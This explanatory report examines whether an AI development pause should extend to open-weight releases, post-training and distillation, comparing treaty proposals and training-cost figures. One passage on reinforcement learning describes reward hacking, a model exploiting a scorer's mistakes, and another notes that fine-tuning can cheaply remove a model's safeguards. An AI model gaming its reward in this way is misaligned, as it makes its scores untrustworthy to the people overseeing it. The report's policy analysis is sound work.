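# Extending an AI pause to open-weight releases, post-training and distillation

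## How AI models are trained, adapted and released

A pause on AI development is a halt to some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. Companies can adopt one voluntarily, and governments can impose one by law. Most proposals cover the largest training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce the strongest models. Some would also restrict three activities that don't require such a run: publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, training an existing model further, and training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Whether a pause should include these activities depends a good deal on how developers build a model and what they release.

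The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. A model's predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Their development is unusually easy to follow because Ai2 published the whole process. The models are well short of the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, so their costs are a guide to how spending divides between stages but a poor guide to how much a leading company spends.

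### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights after every batch to improve its predictions. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, Ai2 used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. The run took about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips (graphics processors, or GPUs, built for data centres) and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Two short stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data and one on long documents.

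The result is a base model, which has acquired a great deal of knowledge and skill but continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Ettinger and colleagues count the two short stages as part of building this base model, but that is a convention. Both stages start from existing weights, as fine-tuning does, so a legal definition would have to specify whether they count as part of building the base model.

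Very few organisations can run a thousand such chips for a month and a half, though doing so costs less than many people expect. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo took about 56 days on its cluster, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip per hour. That figure leaves out most of the experiments that led to the recipe. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that the whole Olmo 3 family used 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82.2% of them for development: trial runs, failed runs and tests of alternatives. At the same $2 rate, that comes to about $17 million, excluding the computing that Ai2 used to generate artificial training data. A newcomer who copies the published recipe can skip much of the development work.

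### Counting the arithmetic

Prices and chips change, so researchers and regulators often measure a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations, which is a count of arithmetic steps. A rough formula serves for most purposes:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. For Olmo 3, the total is 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

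The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open model series from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about nine times as much as Olmo's, although it has fifty times as many parameters.

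A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule forbids a training run or requires the developer to report it. An illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover DeepSeek's run but not Olmo's. The formula counts the tokens a model trains on but omits the text it generates for its own practice, and generating that text takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

### Post-training

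Post-training is any training that changes the weights after pretraining. It makes a base model usable and, increasingly, more capable. Ai2 post-trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, with three methods in turn. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. In preference tuning, the developer trains the model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one in each pair. Ai2 used a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method suits mathematics and code well because a program can check an answer or run a test.

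The GPU-hours below are Morrison and colleagues' figures for the final runs that produced the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The last column shows the cost at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | Product | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Early base model | 1,050,287 | $2.1 million |
| Selected data and long documents | Finished base model | 52,555 | $105,000 |
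| Supervised fine-tuning | Model that answers and reasons in steps | 18,070 | $36,000 |
| Preference tuning | Model tuned towards better answers | 661 | $1,300 |
| Reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 Think | 95,900 | $192,000 |

Pretraining took about 86% of these hours and reinforcement learning 8%. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning and 8 to 13 on tests of following instructions, compared with the preference-tuned version. Most of the computing for reinforcement learning went into generating the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning's share to grow as developers train models to reason at greater length and to carry out long sequences of actions with software tools. This forecast comes from a small, open laboratory, but growth is plausible.

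After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. They did no new pretraining, which bears directly on the scope of a pause.

Far more people can also do post-training than pretraining, provided they have the weights. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B*, the announcement of an earlier model, reports that models of that generation, up to the 32-billion-parameter size, can be fine-tuned on a single server of H100s. Such a server typically holds eight chips, so at $2 per chip per hour it rents for about $16 an hour. For *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model was trained on, researchers applied all three methods to the published 7-billion-parameter Olmo and used eight GPUs for the preference tuning. By contrast, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that adjusts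 every parameter of the DeepSeek-V4 models on large clusters of Huawei's Ascend chips. A rule on post-training therefore has to deal with work ranging from an afternoon on one rented server to an industrial project.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student picks up much of the teacher's skill for less than developing it from scratch would cost. A developer who can query the teacher through an ordinary account doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. Companies also distil their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate V4 specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, then used them as teachers for the single model it released.

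### Release

Developers release a finished model in one of two ways. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access through a chat service or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). Running a trained model is called inference. Because the developer handles every request, it can filter prompts and answers, watch accounts for misuse, add safeguards later and withdraw the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls.

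In an open-weight release, the developer posts the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, distinguishes this from full open source, which also includes the training data and code. Olmo 3 comes with all of these, but many models that their developers call open do not. The weights are what matter for risk. Özcan and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall them once they are public, and that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it at little cost, sometimes by accident while adapting it for something harmless. Licences forbid certain uses but are often hard to enforce.

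A developer can offer a model through its own service and also release the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened K3, a model from its Kimi brand, to users of its website and API and promised to release the full weights by 27 July (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot could still have withheld the weights at that stage, but it has since released them under its own licence.

Running a large model takes far more hardware than downloading it. A 32-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and even on many laptops, according to *Olmo 3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by a member of the Olmo team. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes, or eighteen such GPUs. That is out of reach for most hobbyists, but not for a company, a university, a government, or a criminal group with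 money to rent a few servers.

### What a pause on pretraining leaves open

If the leading developers paused only the pretraining of new frontier models, every existing model would remain in place. Developers could keep improving those models with reinforcement learning, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.1. Rivals could buy access to them, collect their answers and train their own models on them. Any company could publish weights it had kept private, and people who already held open weights could keep adapting them. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) observes that measures to slow AI down can restrict data centres and APIs, but not files already on thousands of machines.

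A small real example came at the end of 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Current Claude models stayed available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), and smaller-scale internal research continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Rojas also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, which presumably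 slows post-training too. No rule required that, and a rule limited to pretraining would not require it either.

How much this matters depends on what a pause is for. It may aim to stop the most capable models from improving, because people fear a system that its developers cannot control or that arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. It may also aim to prevent proliferation, the policy literature's term for capabilities spreading to more people, groups and states. In that case, people fear what someone might do with an existing model, such as mount a cyberattack.

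Restrictions on open-weight releases, large post-training runs and distillation would each serve some aims of a pause better than others. A cap on large reinforcement learning runs would hold back the strongest models but wouldn't stop someone from removing a downloaded model's safeguards with a small fine-tuning run. Halting new open-weight releases would slow the spread of capabilities but do little to stop closed developers from improving their models in private. Limits on distillation would mostly hinder developers who are trying to catch up, unless the limits also covered a company's use of its own models as teachers.

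It is unclear whether a pause on pretraining alone would increase or reduce proliferation. With no new frontier models, there would be less to copy or leak. But if the pause binds only the leading developers, everyone else gets time to catch up, and they may not be far behind. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its strongest model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, based on the company's own results on reasoning benchmarks. Someone who worries mainly about proliferation could accept further closed development but still want open releases to stop, while someone who worries mainly about losing control of a future system could hold roughly the opposite view.

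These choices became practical questions in the summer of 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes two letters published within five days of each other in late July. One was an industry letter to US policymakers in favor of open weights. In the other, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI signed the industry letter, and its chief scientist signed the employees' letter.

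## What existing pause proposals cover

Neither of the letters from July 2026 sets out a pause. In the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the 1,386 signatories ask only for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and name no activity that anyone should stop. They argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and legal means to slow down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

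Dario Amodei signed too, and in September he went somewhat further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. Embedded evaluators could make a later pause easier to check, but they don't pause anything themselves.

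Older proposals do name something to stop, and they disagree about what.

### Caps on training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. It also said that the pause did not apply to AI development in general, and it asked researchers to work on making existing systems safer and more reliable. Read literally, the quoted phrase covers fine-tuning that makes an older model more powerful than GPT-4, but the title suggests that the pause was meant for the largest training runs. The letter didn't mention published weights.

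An early draft treaty for a global compute cap goes much further. It would have every state prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would stay legal but regulated, for example through security requirements and outside audits. The treaty has no article on open-weight models, but the prohibition would still cover those above the cap, because a developer who posts the weights transfers them and everyone who downloads them possesses them. It would be illegal to keep a copy of DeepSeek-V4's larger model, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing that would be very hard, because copies already exist and nobody has a list of the people who hold them. The treaty is oddly permissive about research, since its definitions include "algorithmic improvement" but no article prohibits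 it.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) also draws its line at GPT-4. It counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if the model has more than 10¹² parameters, was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. DeepSeek-V4 falls just short of the FLOP figure but would count because it has 1.6 trillion parameters. Under the group's proposal, an international agency would have to approve deployments, as well as training runs for models above a certain size (the group suggests 1 billion parameters as an example).

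PauseAI doesn't discuss post-training, distillation or open weights by name. Its capability test would presumably cover a fine-tuned or distilled model that beats GPT-4, and posting weights presumably counts as deployment. For the longer term, the group suggests limits on publishing new training algorithms and ways to run existing models more efficiently. It expects training costs to keep falling, perhaps until consumer hardware is enough for training.

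The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2025, would let development continue at first. Developers of models above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This power would presumably cover reinforcement learning runs as well as pretraining runs, but posting the weights of a finished model is harder to describe as development.

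### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It contains fifteen articles that governments could adopt, with a commentary on each. The researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could well cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. They want to delay it until people can build it safely, potentially for decades, while letting everyone keep using today's AI.

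The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. Scher and colleagues chose these two because they lead the field and because a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone. The council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

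Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand, give the technical body supervised access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if it finds worrying capabilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement.

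These limits are low. Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model well short of the frontier, cost about $2.1 million to pretrain, and its 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP put it slightly over the Strict Threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. The duty to report begins at the amount of computing that sixteen H100 chips can do in 7.3 days, which costs about $5,600 at $2 per chip per hour.

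Scher and colleagues set the ban's compute threshold below the level at which they expect current methods to become dangerous, partly to leave a margin for better methods. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but they use compute because inspectors can measure it and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training.

Within the monitored band, developers may use only techniques on the "AI Technique Whitelist", which the technical body maintains. The list covers model architectures, training algorithms, ways of generating training data and much else. Inspectors check the code against it, and a novel method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Under supervision, an exempt run may exceed even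 the 10²⁴ limit.

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites or evading the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

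The case for these limits rests on an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The ban applies to training runs a hundred times larger than the reporting threshold. If research continued at its past rate, a run at the reporting threshold would match a present-day run at the ban in about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. A week of training on sixteen chips would then produce roughly what the draft now forbids. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

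### The missing rule on weights

None of the draft's fifteen articles restricts the release of model weights. Article VIII, which prohibits some research, comes closest. Ai2 published the data, code and training recipe for Olmo 3 along with the weights. If a similar release included a recipe that made training dramatically cheaper, the recipe could count as prohibited research, but the weights would not.

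Appendix C of the draft describes how governments might reach the agreement in six stages, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. The appendix contains no rule on releasing weights either. In the second stage, the two governments would notify each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. An open-weight release might count as a deployment, but the plan would require only notice of it. In a separate list of steps governments could take today, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and evaluations related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

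According to the commentary on Article IV, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models on more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many such models would be public by the time an agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using those weights, but feasible to stop large modifications. This reasoning is adequate for past releases, but nothing in the articles would forbid a company from posting the weights of a powerful closed model the day after the agreement took effect.

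The omission is odder because three of the same researchers had stressed the importance of release controls a few months earlier. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed the measures a halt might need and assessed five plans against them. They concluded that restricting open release is essential to most of the plans, because models could become impossible to control once they have spread. They saw no technological hurdle to such a restriction, but they gave their lowest readiness rating to models that resist fine-tuning towards dangerous capabilities.

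Barnett and colleagues proposed two of the five plans themselves. One, "Last-minute Wake-up", is for a world where governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. It bans some research and limits the release of the most capable models. If existing models pose a risk, it may also restrict their post-training and use.

The most likely explanation for the difference is timing. The November draft assumes that governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, so there would be nothing very dangerous to release.

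### The proposals side by side

The entries for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and for Amodei's essay cover their main terms only.

| Proposal | Pretraining | Post-training | Distillation | Open-weight release | Use of existing models | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | Pause of at least six months above GPT-4 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Continues, with a turn towards safety |
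| Compute-cap treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | No separate rule; ban on developing systems above the cap | Not addressed | Ban on transfer above the cap | Ban on possession and use above the cap | Not addressed |
| PauseAI | Ban above GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee safety | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not named, but deployments need approval | Not addressed | Possible limits on publishing algorithms |
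| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a threshold; pause if risks are unacceptable | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Last-minute Wake-up (Barnett and colleagues) | Strict compute limits | Restrictions if existing models pose a risk | Not addressed | Limits for the most capable models | Restrictions if existing models pose a risk | Ban on relevant research |
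| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval from 10²² | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Not addressed | Not addressed | Continues, with monitoring of larger chip clusters | Ban or monitoring for four categories |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No limit; request for tools to set the pace | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | No limit; request for tools to pace automated AI development |
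| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | No limit; coordination on pace | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Existing proposals cover distillation least. Training a student model is still training, so a compute threshold covers it if the run is large enough. The MIRI draft could cover somewhat more, because inspectors of a monitored run would see that the training data came from another model, and the technical body could leave distillation off its list of permitted techniques. Neither measure would cover a student trained with less than 10²² FLOP.

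### Why the authors chose a narrow or wide scope

What a pause proposal covers depends largely on the risk it is meant to address. Scher and colleagues write mainly about people losing control of a future system, and someone with that concern can leave present models alone. They also have practical reasons for doing so, since people would keep the benefits of current AI and governments wouldn't need to monitor what everyone does with it. They argue that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

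They accept wide limits on research more reluctantly, conceding that such limits are "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that a cap on compute alone would let progress from research continue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

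A pause on training alone leaves existing models unrestricted, which may no longer be safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the day did not seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They added that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Less than a year later, *Pacing the Frontier* stated that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, the case for restricting only training has weakened quickly. Under a training ban, developers could still use the best existing models to find better algorithms, and an open-weight release would let anyone with enough hardware do the same. Barnett and colleagues argue more generally that once dangerous systems exist, rules on training matter less and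 rules on use matter more.

There are also political reasons to keep the list of demands short. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could sign a request for pacing tools within days of his company signing a letter in favour of open weights. A call to stop publishing weights would have openly contradicted that letter. This is a reason to expect broad coalitions to avoid the subject, whatever its merits.

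### How a pause would end

The 2023 letter proposed a pause of at least six months, in the hope that this would be long enough to agree on shared safety rules. The compute-cap treaty lets an international agency lift the ban if there is "compelling evidence" that the agency can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. PauseAI wants to ban training above GPT-4 until developers can guarantee safety and there is strong democratic control, and accepts that the ban might never end.

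Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, and suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution

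Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's third condition would require strong proliferation controls before the pause could end, yet the draft would not restrict the release of weights during the pause.

Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave. For an AI agreement, he assumes a compute cap that governments raise in steps and asks what should trigger each step. He thinks a good trigger should, in order of importance, track the real level of risk, leave states some sovereignty, be easy to verify and have precedent.

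No candidate condition for ending a pause does well on all four criteria. A fixed time limit is simple to verify and has plenty of precedent, but reaching the date doesn't show that the risk has fallen, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the risk best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. A period without AI accidents is easy to observe, but someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause an accident. The absence of accidents during a pause is also weak evidence about the safety of the stronger systems that would follow it.

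Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the states hadn't agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the pause for two more years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, and signatories could then respond if an outsider began building one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and a departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

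The two designs also have opposite defaults. Under Finke's plan, the pause ends unless the parties agree to continue it, so a government that wants to resume can refuse. Under the MIRI draft, the restrictions stay unless the council agrees to relax them, so either the United States or China can keep them in force. Someone who thinks a premature restart would be catastrophic will prefer the MIRI draft, but a government unsure of the danger is more likely to sign Finke's plan.

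Both proposals were designed around training, which developers can stop and restart. If governments relax a compute cap too early, they can lower it again before the next run, but they cannot recall model weights that people have already copied. A limit on open-weight releases would therefore need stricter conditions for relaxation, or an intermediate step. One candidate is structured access, listed by Barnett and colleagues, in which a developer gives a limited set of users controlled access to a model before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

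## Capping large fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs

The case for capping post-training as well as pretraining has two premises and a conclusion:

- Post-training can make a model much more capable.
- Developers can apply it to models that already exist.
- Therefore the best models will keep improving under a pretraining-only pause.

Post-training can improve existing models. Ai2 improved Olmo 3 with three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning models, published in January 2025, on a base model it had released a few weeks earlier. It is less clear how much post-training adds, and for how long. The case for capping large runs also assumes that large gains require large runs. If developers can get most of the gain with little compute, a cap won't stop them.

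### How much post-training adds

Before reasoning models appeared, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving a finished model in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The techniques helped on different tests, so they converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the technique. For example, a gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

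Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much compute to train. Fine-tuning Toolformer used about 0.1% of its pretraining compute.

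These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers rather than running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains were also narrow. For example, a calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would, but didn't help on many other language tests.

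*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is stronger evidence because it followed one model through one long run. The run started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped supervised fine-tuning. At each step, a program checked sixteen of the model's answers to each question. After 10,400 steps, the model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, up from 15.6% at the start and well above the average human competitor.

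Some of that rise probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, which base models don't do reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same research, reports that the base model had seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning in pretraining, including answers that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted on the web. Reinforcement learning may therefore have drawn out ability the model already had. That would hardly weaken the case for a cap, because other existing base models may have untapped ability too.

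How much reinforcement learning adds depends heavily on the starting point, and also on the subject. Reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 came after two other kinds of post-training and added only 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. Guo and colleagues saw no huge improvement over V3 in software engineering, where tests were too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. For tasks such as writing, no program can reliably score the answers. A second model can score them, but over a long run the model in training may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

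### Larger runs and diminishing returns

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. Leading companies soon used much more. The paper reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel, analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis, wrote that expanding this kind of training was producing major capability gains.

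Reinforcement learning may have taken more compute than pretraining in some cases. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. This claim is second-hand and deserves caution, but if it's true, a pause limited to pretraining would have missed more than half of that model's training compute.

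Khatri and colleagues also studied how the gains change as runs grow. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and fitted this curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of unseen problems the model solves after a run that uses compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes half its gain at C_mid, three-quarters at three times that compute and nine-tenths at nine times. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

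On this evidence, a developer who can't pretrain a new base model will eventually get little from more reinforcement learning on the old one. But more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated performance ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. A compute cap would not prevent improvements like the more precise arithmetic.

The gains from reinforcement learning may also have no ceiling within reach. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a curve that levels off with one on which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, and both fitted the observed runs well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Post-training does add a lot of capability, but nobody knows how much more existing models could gain from it.

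### The 10²³ FLOP cap

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the only pause proposal so far with a numerical limit on post-training, which it sets at 10²³ FLOP. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, even if it looks like more pretraining.

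Without that provision, a company could resume pretraining an old model on new web pages and claim the higher limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues also require developers to count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic.

The draft's cap rests on the view that governments can't stop people from using released weights but can stop large modifications, which need many chips for a long time. A run of 10²³ FLOP would take about 73 days on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

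The 10²³ limit is more arbitrary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²² but does not separately derive this one. It acknowledges much uncertainty about how post-training compute affects performance. The institute mainly aims to prevent superintelligence, so it can tolerate some improvement in old models. Someone who wants to stop capabilities from improving at all would need a stricter rule.

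Under the cap of 10²³ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 32 billion active parameters on about 520 billion tokens (10²³ / (6 × 32 billion)). Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Job | Approximate FLOP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| One pass through DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data | 1 × 10²¹ | 1% |
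| Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think | 2 to 7 × 10²² | 17–68% |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 2 to 7 × 10²² | 18–71% |
| Pretraining Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens | 1 × 10²⁴ | More than 1,000% |

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's fine-tuning data had about 805,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. The model uses 37 billion parameters at a time, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study.

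The reinforcement learning estimates use Epoch AI's method, which multiplies GPU-hours by the chip's top speed and by the fraction of that speed a run achieves. Epoch assumes a fraction of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, lower than the 15–35% it assumes for pretraining, because generating text leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

A cruder method puts R1-Zero slightly above the cap. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 3.75% of that is 1.2 × 10²³. But this method assumes that the chips did as much arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. The training settings also support the lower figure. DeepSeek trained on 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million answers in total. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, generating and training on them would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, though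 this estimate leaves out some of the extra arithmetic that long texts require.

DeepSeek's run, the best-known demonstration of reinforcement learning, would probably have been under the cap. It was still well above 10²², so under the draft DeepSeek would have needed approval from inspectors, who could have refused it for using a method that wasn't on the list of permitted techniques. For a run of this size, the need for approval would matter more than the cap.

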